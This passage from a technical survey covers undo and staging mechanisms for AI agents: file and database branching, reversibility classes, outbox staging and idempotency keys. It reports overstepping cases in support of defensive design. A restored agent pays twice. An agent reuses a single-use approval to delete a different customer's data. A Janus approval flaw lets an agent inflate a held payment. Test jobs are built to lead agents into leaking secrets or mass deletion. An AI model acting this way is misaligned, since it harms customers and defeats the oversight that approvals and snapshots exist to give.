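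Copy-on-write snapshots cover everything in a folder. To take one, the file system notes which blocks on the disk make up the current files, without copying them. When a program later changes a block, the file system writes the new version somewhere else and the snapshot keeps pointing to the old one. A snapshot takes up almost no space at first and grows only as the files change. Btrfs and ZFS, two widely used file systems, work this way. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, object that each requires its own disk format and that neither has a command for merging a copy's changes back into the original.

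BranchFS is a branching file system for agents that runs on top of an ordinary file system and needs no administrator rights. When an agent first modifies a file on a branch, BranchFS copies the whole file into that branch's folder, and later reads and writes go to the copy. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker so that the original doesn't reappear. A commit applies the deletions and copies the modified files to the parent, while an abort deletes the branch's folder. Several agents can try different solutions on sibling branches. The first branch to commit invalidates the other siblings, so they never have to be merged.

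On a machine with a six-core processor, creating a branch in BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for one kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for one megabyte. Read speed fell from 8,800 to 1,655 megabytes per second, or to 7,236 in a mode that bypasses BranchFS for unmodified files. These delays hardly matter, since a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds to reply. A more serious problem is that a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) can lead out of the branch, and an agent that edits a file through such a link changes the original.

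### Spreadsheets

An Excel workbook in the usual .xlsx format is a zip archive of XML files, with one for each sheet and others for formatting and shared text. Git can restore any committed version of a workbook, but it can't show which cells changed between versions. If an agent changes Travel from 8,000 to 6,800 in a plain-text table, Git displays the old line and the new one. If it makes the same change in a workbook, Git reports only that two binary files differ, because the contents are compressed. Git also can't merge the work of two people who edited different cells.

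Unzipping the workbook first is only partly helpful because each row in the XML is numbered, so inserting a row near the top changes every row below it. Cells also refer to text by its position in a shared list, and those positions can change when Excel saves the file. A readable history requires either a comparison program designed for workbooks or a text export of the values and formulas, kept beside the workbook.

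Excel keeps a version history for workbooks stored in OneDrive or SharePoint, and Google Sheets has one built in. Users can restore earlier versions in both. The software saves versions on its own schedule, so the latest one may contain only some of an agent's edits. Saving a separate copy before the agent starts avoids this problem. A workbook on a local disk also needs a separate copy, because neither service keeps versions of it.

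### Databases

A savepoint returns a database to an earlier state with the least overhead, but it works only within an open transaction. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested savepoints as a way for agents to try alternatives. Savepoints were fast, but an agent could work on only one alternative at a time, because returning to a savepoint discards every change made after it. A transaction that stays open for a long time also prevents the database from removing old row versions.

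Point-in-time recovery uses the write-ahead log to return a database to an earlier state, even after a commit. The administrator keeps a base copy of the database and every log record written since. To return to 10:59 on Tuesday, the database starts from the base copy and replays the log up to 10:59. This can restore any moment the log covers, but it reverts the whole database, including everybody else's work.

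A copy-on-write branch is a second, writable version of a database that shares all unchanged data with its parent, so changes to the branch leave the live database alone. Neon, a hosting service for PostgreSQL databases, creates a branch by marking the point in the log where it splits from its parent. Neon's storage servers then rebuild pages of data from the log when they are needed. Dolt, a database modelled on Git, stores its tables as a tree of chunks and lets branches share identical chunks.

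Ang and colleagues found that Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, partly because Neon starts a separate server process for each branch. Dolt's reads were up to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neither system finished all five of the benchmark's workloads within two hours, and Neon's cloud service allowed at most 20 live branches. But the heaviest workload had 1,000 agents branching at once, while an agent that corrects a ledger needs only one branch and can wait a second or two for it.

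A newer system does better on large tables. Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, added branches to a database called MatrixOne and compared them with ordinary SQL on a table from a nominal 100-gigabyte benchmark:

| Operation | With Git4Data | With ordinary SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the table | 0.20 seconds, 314 KB | 114.6 seconds, 34 GB |
| Listing differences, 1,000 changed rows | 0.19 seconds | 316 seconds |
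| Listing differences, 1,000,000 changed rows | 3.27 seconds | 432 seconds |
| Merging 1,000 changed rows | 0.35 seconds | 322 seconds |
| Merging 1,000,000 changed rows | 16.1 seconds | 471 seconds |

These figures are for a table with a primary key, a column or set of columns that identifies each row. Without a key, listing a million changes took 60 seconds, because the system had to match rows by their contents. Most tables that people rely on have a primary key.

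### One task on a database branch

Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to add loyalty tiers to a customer database:

1. The agent creates branch B1 from the live database, called main, and adds an empty "tier" column there.
2. It creates branch B2 from B1 and fills in the column from each customer's payment history.
3. It runs test queries on B2, which show that nearly every customer has landed in the lowest tier because the thresholds were badly chosen.
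4. It goes back to B1, where the column exists but is still empty, creates branch B3 from it, and fills in the column using new thresholds. This time the tests pass.
5. It merges B3 into main and deletes the other branches.

Customers and staff see none of this until the merge. If every attempt had failed, the agent could have deleted all three branches and left main unchanged.

The merge is difficult because main keeps changing while the agent works. Replacing main with B3 would erase every order that arrived in the meantime. Neon has no merge command, according to Ang and colleagues' comparison, so someone would have to rerun the tested changes on main. Git4Data compares the branch, the live table and the version they both started from. It keeps any change made on only one side. If the same row changed on both sides, the user can choose to fail the merge, keep the live row or take the branch's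 row.

Git4Data might still be unable to finish this job, because its merge requires both versions to have compatible columns and the agent has added a column. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a small database that runs inside a web browser and can merge new tables and columns as well as rows. The database can also "rebase" a branch, which moves the branch's starting point to the latest version of main so the agent can continue with current data.

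A merge without conflicts can still break a rule. Suppose the balances add up to 13,000 euros and their total may not exceed 14,000. The agent adds 800 to Equipment on its branch while a colleague adds 700 to Travel on main. Each version obeys the rule and the changes are in different rows, but the merged total is 14,500. Gou and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for their system. The tests in step 3 therefore need to run again on the merged result before it becomes final.

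Branches are already in heavy commercial use, at least for analytical data. *GitLake* (2026) reports that Bauplan, a data platform, has run millions of jobs across hundreds of thousands of branches. It recommends the merge as a natural point for a person to review an agent's work.

### What a branch leaves out

A database branch copies the database but not the programs connected to it. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent working in a Python session that has already read the layout of the tables. If only the database branches, the session keeps using outdated information about the database. If only the session branches, its trial updates go to the shared database.

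Rolling back files can also leave them out of sync with a database. For example, Git can restore Monday's version of a project's code while the database still holds Friday's data. *Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that gives files, databases and a search index a common branch. The layer labels each version of a record with the branches that can see it, and adds a matching filter to every query. A merge first stores the new versions in every system, hidden from readers, and then makes them all visible with one update to a central database. That update plays the same role as the commit record in a write-ahead log. Queries took 1.12 to 1.75 times as long as without the layer, and the protection works only if every program accesses the data through the layer.

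Some hosting companies now include more than the database in a branch. Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?* lists stored files and the user login service as parts of a branch. But a branch doesn't include a payment provider or mail server outside the platform. A branch of live data also contains customers' real e-mail addresses, so a test that triggers a notification could reach them. The test therefore needs its own mail and payment credentials that cannot send anything to the outside world.

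*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with remote services that offer no snapshots. The system takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs, and records a compensating action for each supported request to a remote service. For example, it saves the old values in a database row before the agent changes them. A rollback restores the local snapshot and then runs the recorded compensating actions. The system added 1 to 3 percent to completion time in system and database administration tasks. It can't undo a remote request that has no compensating action.

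### The agent's memory and the world

Many agent frameworks offer "checkpoints", a word that can give a false sense of security. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an agent's state at time *t* as a pair, (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). The epistemic state, *E*ₜ, is the agent's context and everything it has learned. The world state, *W*ₜ, is the set of changes its actions have made outside the agent. Because the epistemic state is text, a program can always restore it by cutting off the later part. Whether the world state can be restored depends on what the agent did.

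Restoring only the ledger or only the agent's memory leaves the two inconsistent. If somebody restores only the ledger, the agent's memory still has Travel at 6,800 euros when the ledger is back at 8,000. If somebody restores only the memory, the agent may subtract the 1,200 euros again.

*AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) restores an agent's memory from checkpoints, which save the session history, the record of tool calls, the environment variables and the intermediate reasoning. In the experiment, agents worked in four steps, finding abstracts of research papers and then writing an introduction, an analysis and a discussion. Two prompting methods were compared for each of the three writing steps, which gives eight combinations. Running every combination from the beginning takes 8 × 4 = 32 steps, while returning to checkpoints takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, because combinations that start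 the same way share their early steps. AgentGit was the fastest of the four frameworks tested. But the agents only searched and wrote text, so the experiment shows that checkpoints save work, not that they can undo a change to a database.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how restoring only an agent's memory can cause new damage. In their example, an agent has to send 500 dollars to Bob. It invents a reference number and the bank makes the transfer, but then the agent crashes because another service returned a malformed reply. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent no longer remembers paying, so it invents a new reference number and pays again. The bank's duplicate check looks for a repeated reference number, so it accepts the second payment and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total.

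This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one, using a simulated bank and the Qwen3-32B model. The cause is the missing memory rather than weak reasoning, although Qwen3-32B is far from the strongest model available. A stronger model might check the account's recent payments first, but nothing in its restored memory would give it a reason to.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore permissions it has already used. In a second experiment, an agent received a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data and used it. Restoring the agent to the moment after the approval gave it the approval again, so it could delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only the approval's signature, but the service rejected them when it kept its own list of used approvals.

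Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would get the old response and the call would not run again. If the purpose had changed, the system would block the call until somebody explicitly started a new branch. They had not built this when they published, and the second model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) presents a working repair for the software that saves and loads checkpoints. Planarian also gives the agent a description of the restored state and earlier attempts, which is a sensible precaution in any system that restores a checkpoint.

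### Keeping snapshots out of the agent's reach

A snapshot doesn't protect against an agent that can delete it. At PocketOS, the backups that the customer could see disappeared with the volume. Even without harmful intent, an agent may delete old snapshots to free up space, or unintentionally delete a project's backups along with the project.

This seems to conflict with Waghmare and Sufi's condition that whoever restores a state must already have the authority to do so. Separating the permissions resolves the conflict. An agent can be allowed to create a snapshot, and perhaps to open one as a new branch, without being allowed to delete snapshots or shorten how long the system keeps them. The token or account that allows deletion or shorter retention should not be on the machine where the agent works, since agents read configuration files and could find it there.

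A separate Git working tree shares its repository with the original folder, so an agent working in either one can still delete branches or rewrite history for both. A copy of the repository on a server that rejects such changes is much safer.

Keeping one copy with a different company or in a different account also helps. Neon's *Roadmap* lists exporting backups to customer-controlled storage as a planned feature. For now, Neon customers can make an outside copy with PostgreSQL's own export tools.

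### Damage found late

Snapshots and logs take up storage, so most services eventually delete them. This matters most for silent corruption, which may go unnoticed until the copies needed to undo it are gone. In July 2025, Neon's *Branching* listed a default restore window of one day, which customers could extend to 7 or 30 days depending on their plan. Neon (2025) later raised the default for keeping scheduled daily backups from 1 day to 14.

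Suppose an agent tidying a ledger at 10:00 on Monday 2 March 2026 changes a hotel bill from 450 to 540 euros. The accountant compares the ledger with the bank statement at the end of the month. The table shows how far back the company could go if she found the error on Tuesday 31 March or, if other work delayed her, on Friday 3 April.

| What the company keeps | Oldest state available on 31 March | Oldest state available on 3 April |
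|---|---|---|
| Restore window of 1 day | 30 March | 2 April |
| Restore window of 7 days | 24 March | 27 March |
| Daily backups for 14 days | 17 March | 20 March |
| Restore window of 30 days | 1 March | 4 March |
| A snapshot on the first of each month, for 90 days | 1 January | 1 February |

With any of the first three, every state the company can restore already contains the wrong amount. With the 30-day window, the company can still restore the correct amount on 31 March, but not from 10:00 on 1 April. Only the monthly snapshots work on both dates, because the 1 March snapshot is still available.

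Keeping a few old snapshots is cheap. Databricks, which owns Neon, published indicative monthly prices per gigabyte of 35 cents for live data, 20 cents for restore history and 9 cents for snapshots. At those prices, a full-size snapshot of a 50-gigabyte ledger costs $4.50 a month, compared with $17.50 for the ledger itself. A long restore window can return the database to any minute of the recent past, and a few monthly snapshots add older restore points.

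Restoring the whole ledger from 1 March would erase a month of legitimate entries. The company can instead open the snapshot as a separate branch, look up the hotel bill there and correct that one row in the current ledger. Knowing which row to look up is harder. A comparison between 1 March and 31 March lists every row that anyone added or changed during the month, and 540 euros is a plausible price for a hotel, so the error doesn't stand out. The accountant found it only because she had the bank statement.

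## Which actions cannot be undone, and how can they be held back?

If an agent enters the wrong amount for a hotel bill in a company's ledger, the company can correct the entry a month later. But restoring a snapshot won't undo an e-mail that gave a client the wrong amount. Software that supervises an agent therefore needs to know, before a tool call runs, whether anyone could undo it. It can then let most calls through and hold back those that can't be undone.

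### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes for this purpose, each with a suggested rule for the agent:

| Class | What is possible after the call | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs undoing, because the call changed nothing | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
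| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the consequence | Never act without explicit permission |

A call belongs in R1 only if it meets all three conditions from the previous section: a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may contain every old value, for example, but nobody can use it to undo the change without permission to write those values back. A call with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4.

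In the ledger example, the class often depends on what somebody did beforehand:

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the ledger | R0 | R0 |
| Changing the Travel and Equipment balances | R4 | R1, if the system saved the old balances first |
| Updating the workbook | R4 | R1, if the system saved a copy first |
| E-mailing the budget holder | R4 | R4 |

The balance updates start in R4 because that is where Waghmare and Sufi put a general tool for changing data in SQLite, a small database stored in a single file. The tool commits each change before it returns, so a later rollback command cannot undo it. The updates move to R1 if the system saves the old balances and confirms the save before running them. If the save fails, they stay in R4.

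Preparation can't lower the e-mail's class, because deleting the message doesn't undo the fact that the budget holder has read it. The workbook would also no longer belong in R1 if a colleague sent the new figures to the bank before anyone noticed a mistake.

Zhai and colleagues also separate compensable from irreversible actions, as does *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate programs through the screen. But *Task-State Governance* counts a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. That seems right for the expense correction, since a second e-mail an hour later would repair nearly all the harm, but it would be badly wrong for a list of salaries sent to the wrong client. The harm depends on what the recipient does with the information, which nobody can tell from the tool call. Putting every such message in R4 is cautious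 but means more interruptions.

*Task-State Governance* also has a sensible rule for the undo button. Before a rollback, a dialog shows the user which steps the program can restore and which effects it can't reverse.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help classify 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are in R4 and only about one in seven is in R1. This doesn't show that most changes made by agents are irreversible, because the study counted tools rather than calls and labelled each tool by the most drastic thing it can do.

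Under MCP, a tool's supplier can attach hints to it, for instance that it only reads data or that it can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes and compared them with their own labels for the 481 tools where a comparison was possible. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave a stricter class for 85 of these and a looser one for 33. Ten tools they labeled irreversible had hints describing them as read-only. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the hints cannot express that an action is compensable.

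Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from public MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 26 percent had no hints. A single publisher lowered that figure by supplying 45 percent of the tools and filling in every hint on them. Among everyone else's tools, 47 percent had no hints. MCP also has no hint to indicate how to compensate for a call or whether a system can hold it back.

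The 118 differences may not be errors in the hints, because nobody has established that the registry is right. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of the ratings matched the registry, while 67 were in a higher class and 6 in a lower one. Agreement was lowest for R1, the restorable class. The sample included all 31 R1 tools, and Sufi left only one there, moving 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Of the 34 sampled tools in R4, 30 stayed there.

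This check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, he approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. The 51 percent match rate therefore doesn't measure accuracy. It does suggest that people need clearer rules for R1, particularly on who has to carry out the recovery and whether it matters that a change notifies other people.

A tool's name is also sometimes not enough to tell whether its action can be undone. Closing a browser tab, for example, can be harmless or destructive depending on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in an ordinary text box but Safari did not, and all three lost the text in a rich-text editor. This result is hard to reconcile with the view of Zhai and colleagues that a task's tools determine its reversibility before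 it begins.

For all these reasons, the labels are draft judgments. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their software's classification rules, and it passed them all. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows those rules. A company that wants to let agents use R1 tools freely should probably test on its own systems whether each tool's actions can be undone.

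### Undoing an edit after a colleague has made another

Even a correct R1 label can mislead when other people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool edit a text file, in some cases made a second edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried to undo only the first edit. They compared three methods on four versions of the text:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
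|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and colleague's kept, 4 of 4 |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 |

Restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work in all eight runs that included any. A test that only compared the file with the original would have counted those runs as successes, because the original was fully restored. The three-way merge avoids this by comparing the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and removing only what the agent changed. When both edits affected the same line, the merge could not separate them and left the decision to a person.

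A similar mistake can happen in Git. Suppose a contributor makes a commit after the agent's, and somebody then tries to undo the agent's commit with the usual command for taking back the latest one. The command removes the contributor's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. In the experiment, the contributor's file was still on the disk, so the work was not lost, but the history was wrong. Checking first that the latest commit is still the agent's prevents this.

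The SQLite version is worse. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted both. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started.

The same thing can happen to the running balances in the ledger. Suppose the agent lowers Travel from 8,000 to 6,800 euros, and a colleague then books a train ticket for 300, bringing the balance to 7,100. If somebody restores the saved balance of 8,000, the ticket disappears from the total. Waghmare and Sufi tested a safer reversal, which writes the old value back only if the row still contains what the agent left there. In this case it would find 7,100 instead of 6,800 and change nothing. In their tests it preserved the later change every time, and it still undid the agent's change when the later one was in a different row.

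A compensating entry would work better here. Adding 1,200 to the current balance gives 8,300 and preserves whatever the colleague booked in the meantime. So compensation (R2) can be safer than restoration (R1) for a number that several people change, even though R2 is nominally the weaker class.

The tests used small artificial files and databases, and the researchers chose the cases to look for weaknesses, so the results don't measure how often an undo destroys later work. They also made the changes one after another, so the tests don't cover two people writing at the same moment. But restoring a whole-file snapshot will erase later edits in any file, because the snapshot contains none of them.

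### The outbox pattern

The only protection against an R4 mistake is to stop it beforehand. Asking a person to approve each action can do this, but it can mean many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi took 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replayed them through software that requires approval for actions rated R2 and above. The software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption.

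Staging lets the agent keep working while the effect waits. Programmers already have a standard method for this with messages, called the transactional outbox, which Richardson (2025) describes in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*. It is for programs that must change a database and also send a message. Either order is risky, because the program may fail between the two. The solution is to store the message in the database as part of the same transaction. For the expense correction, it would work like this:

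1. The tool opens a transaction and updates both balances.
2. In the same transaction, it adds a row to a table called the outbox, containing the budget holder's address, the text of the e-mail and a unique number.
3. The transaction commits. If it aborts instead, the e-mail disappears together with the two updates.
4. A separate program, the relay, finds the row in the outbox, sends the e-mail and marks the row as sent.

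The relay therefore sends the e-mail only if the correction has committed, and if the relay crashes before sending it, it finds the row again when it restarts. Morling's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* notes that this method gives eventual consistency, not full ACID guarantees. The budget holder learns of the correction a few seconds after it commits, or later if the mail server is down.

The relay may also send a message twice if it crashes after sending it but before marking the row. Richardson's remedy is for the receiving program to record the numbers of the messages it has already handled. A budget holder who gets the same e-mail twice can delete one, but a bank has to recognise a repeated payment. An outbox helps the bank do this, because the message's number is stored in the database and stays the same when the relay tries again. But it would not have prevented the double payment to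 Bob if the restored agent had added a second row with a new number.

Richardson warns that a developer may forget to put the message in the outbox. An agent can also bypass the outbox if it still has a tool that sends mail directly. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) addresses this by placing a proxy in front of the tool servers. The proxy intercepts every call that has an effect, keeps it in an outbox, and passes it on only after the job has committed and the decision to allow the call is on disk. The tool servers need no modification and never receive a refused call. The checks and logging added a median of about 5 milliseconds per step with one job running, and 13 milliseconds with eight.

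While preparing an experiment, Arslan found a serious flaw in how Janus handled approvals. The system tied a person's approval to the agent's current attempt at a step, but not to what the agent had proposed. An agent that had asked for approval of a payment of 100 could change the amount to 1,000,000 before the person answered, and the approval would count for the new amount. Janus had passed all its own checks before Arslan found the flaw, and the first repair left five other ways to change a proposal while it awaited approval. Any system that holds effects for approval needs to tie each approval to the exact recipient, amount and text that the person saw.

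### Staging a whole job

An outbox table coordinates one database with its messages but does not cover the workbook. *Cordon* extends staging to everything an agent does in one job. It uses software that sits between the agent and its tools and processes the job in phases.

In the prepare phase, the agent works as usual, but its local changes go into "shadow state", a private version of the files. If the agent updates the workbook and reads it again, it sees the new figures, while everyone else still sees the old ones. Cordon runs the agent's commands in a temporary copy of the workspace, blocks network access by default, and records what the commands change. E-mails and other external effects go into an outbox, where each entry contains the destination, the content, the data it came from, any approval it still needs, and a number for recognising duplicates.

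In the validate phase, Cordon checks the whole job at once, which matters when every step looks acceptable by itself. In the main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains an API key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to the team on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs to read logs and the team expects notifications, but the message may reveal the key. Because Cordon has recorded that the message came from the summary and the summary from the log, it can stop the message even if the summary no longer contains the key word for word.

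In the commit phase, Cordon first writes a list of everything it is about to change or send. It then copies the shadow files into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If validation fails, Cordon discards the shadow files and cancels the messages.

Cordon also uses the list to recover from a crash. If it crashes before starting to make the job's changes, it aborts the job. If it crashes during the commit, it compares the files with the list and either finishes the commit or rolls the changes back. When it can't determine how far a command got, it requests a manual review. It doesn't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

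For the expense correction, the workbook and the e-mail fit this plan well. The ledger is harder to handle because the prototype's shadow state covers files and some settings, but not tables on a database server. Someone would have to connect the shadow state to a database branch like those described in the previous section. Cordon either blocks changes it can't stage or records them as outside its protection.

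### The test of 45 risky jobs

Cordon's developers tested it on 45 jobs that led an agent to break a rule. The jobs came from six areas, including programming, office work and customer support, and each had one of five problems:

- writing to a sensitive file
- doing the same through an innocent-looking command
- sending out a secret from earlier in the session
- using a command to send out something derived from a secret
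- deleting a large number of files at once

All the runs used the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model.

Without protection, the violation took effect in all 45 jobs. Versions of existing defences stopped it in 14, missed it in 26, and detected it in the other 5 only after it had happened. Cordon stopped it before commit in all 45.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. The 14 combines the results of nine kinds of defence, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners, each tested separately on only five of the jobs. It doesn't show how well all nine would work together, which is how a careful company would use them. Cordon's developers wrote the jobs and built their own versions of the defences instead of testing the commercial products. The five problems also closely match the rules that Cordon checks.

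A perfect score on such a test shows that the mechanism works for the problems it was designed for, but not how many violations Cordon would catch in ordinary use. Mohammadi and colleagues' system did equally well, letting through none of 500 invalid e-mails, and they too limit their claim to actions that someone has classified correctly.

The developers also ran a separate rollback test that is easier to interpret, using five failed jobs with three trials of each. Cordon discarded the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the work could resume in all 15 trials. Git's reset command typically left 73 differences in the files, because it ignores files that nobody has added to Git, and the work could not resume in any trial. When the developers added Git's command for deleting such files, the work could resume in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git had not restored changed file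 permissions.

### What staging costs

The table gives the average time for the 45 jobs, including the wait for approvals:

| How the test answered requests for approval | Average time per job | Requests for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 0 |
| Approve everything | 31.4 seconds | 45 |
| Reject risky actions | 23.6 seconds | 36 |
| A mixture | 31.1 seconds | 40 |

Approving everything made the jobs 23 percent slower. Excluding waiting time, the jobs ran about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, but much of that saving came from cutting dangerous runs short, which would not happen in an ordinary job. Cordon's own work took 22 to 23 percent of the total time, again excluding waiting, and this is a better guide to its effect on ordinary jobs. Commands also take longer to start in a large workspace, because Cordon has to copy the files first.

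The approvals are likely to be the larger burden. The jobs averaged nearly one approval each, and the test answered them with a fixed policy, whereas a busy person will take longer than six seconds. All of these jobs were risky, though, so ordinary work should require fewer approvals. Cordon did not make the agent less successful on harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks. The agent completed 90 percent of one set with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it, and all of the other set either way.

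Staging also means that the agent has to continue without a real reply. When Mohammadi and colleagues' system holds an e-mail, it gives the agent an artificial acknowledgment that the message is in the queue. That is enough for the expense correction, where nothing depends on the budget holder's answer, but not for a task whose next step needs a booking reference. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, agents that continued past one held effect kept 90 percent of their usefulness, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent. A newer model may cope better with placeholders than the GPT-4o they used, but it would still lack the missing information, so a system has to decide at once about any request whose real answer the agent needs.

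The placeholder can also cause trouble later. If the system then refuses to send the e-mail, the agent's context still contains the acknowledgment. Unless the system notifies the agent of the refusal, the agent may tell the user that the budget holder knows about the correction.

### Effects that cannot wait

Some services avoid the placeholder problem by letting an agent ask for a price without buying, or reserve a place that expires unless confirmed. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. If the airline and the hotel had offered either option, the agent could have added up the real prices before spending anything. MCP has no standard hint to tell an agent that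 a service offers these options.

A negotiation has no such step. An agent that bargains with a supplier can't learn the supplier's answer without making an offer, and a placeholder answer would defeat the purpose. It can only withdraw the offer later. By then the supplier may have bought materials or turned away another customer, and withdrawing the offer reverses neither. Trofimov and Novikov examined six agent systems, including Cordon and Atomix (by Mohammadi and colleagues), and found none that controls how outsiders react to an effect. The only protection they see is keeping outsiders from observing the effect before it is final, so a person who lets an agent negotiate has to decide in advance which offers it may make.

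## How can many tool calls be made to succeed or fail together?

Software can finish or undo a job of several tool calls only if it can determine which calls took effect. An error message often doesn't show whether the failed call changed anything.

### Calls that neither clearly succeed nor clearly fail

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* lists four ways in which a tool's reply and its effect can come apart. In accounting work like the ledger job, they might look like this:

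- The database subtracts 1,200 euros from Travel, but the reply gets lost and the agent sees a timeout.
- The subtraction succeeds, but the agent then reads a copy of the database that the change has not reached yet, and still finds 8,000.
- A tool that should create an invoice row and fill in the amount creates the row, leaves the amount empty, and may still report success.
- A colleague has changed the balance since the agent read it, so the database refuses the update.

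The last case is the only one in which the error means that nothing happened. An agent therefore risks the double deduction described earlier if it repeats every failed call, but if it never repeats a call, it will leave the job unfinished when a request never reaches the database.

One remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier sent with the request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns its earlier response without repeating the action. The study computes each key from the agent's identity, the action type, the request's content and a time slot.

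It's safer for the software around the model to create one key per intended action, and store it until the outcome is known, than to compute a key from the action's details. The restored agent paid Bob twice because it had invented a new reference number. A key computed from only the recipient, the amount and the hour would have blocked the second payment if it came within the same hour, but it would also have blocked a second payment of 500 dollars that somebody intended. And if a model rewords an e-mail before trying again, a key computed from the text no longer matches.

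Many services don't accept such keys. The other remedy is a postcondition check, which looks for the state that a successful call should have produced. The study combines the two:

1. The software sends the call with its key.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, the software accepts it.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the software waits briefly and runs the check, which only reads data and so can do no harm.
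4. If the check finds the expected state, the software reports success. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. If the change is missing, it sends the call again with the same key.

Step 2 doesn't catch a tool that does half its work and reports success, because that tool never reaches the check. The check itself also needs careful design. Suppose it tests whether Travel stands at 6,800 euros. The subtraction has succeeded, but a colleague has since booked a train ticket for 300. The balance records money spent, so the ticket has raised it to 7,100. The check fails, and if the database does not recognise keys, the software subtracts another 1,200. A better tool would store the key in the ledger in the same transaction as the subtraction, and the check would look for that key. Somebody has to work out the right condition for every tool, since the call alone doesn't determine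 it.

### What the checks achieved

The researchers tested their method in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The two jobs were to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, 35 percent of calls took effect but timed out, 25 percent had effects that were slow to appear, 15 percent only partly succeeded and 10 percent hit a conflict. Each cell in the table covers 25 runs.

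| Job and fault level | Runs with a duplicate action, plain retries | With checks and keys | Successful runs, plain retries | With checks and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

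The invoice job shows why a correct final state isn't enough. At the high fault level, the agent with plain retries succeeded in 96 percent of runs but repeated an action in 76 percent. A benchmark that checked only the finished invoice would have missed nearly all of the runs with repeated actions.

The improvement is large, but the samples are small. The drop in duplicates is statistically significant in four of the six rows, while the rise in success is significant only in the customer job at the high level. Even with checks and keys, one run in five had a duplicate at that level. The baseline was also weak, because the prompt told the ordinary agent to retry without checking anything. A current model might well look at the account before trying again.

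A separate experiment on the customer job tested checks without retries. Success rose from about 58 to 80 percent, and duplicates fell from 42 to 20 percent. Checking and then retrying did no better, with 72 percent success and 28 percent duplicates. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking, although an agent that never retries can't complete a call that actually failed.

### Sagas

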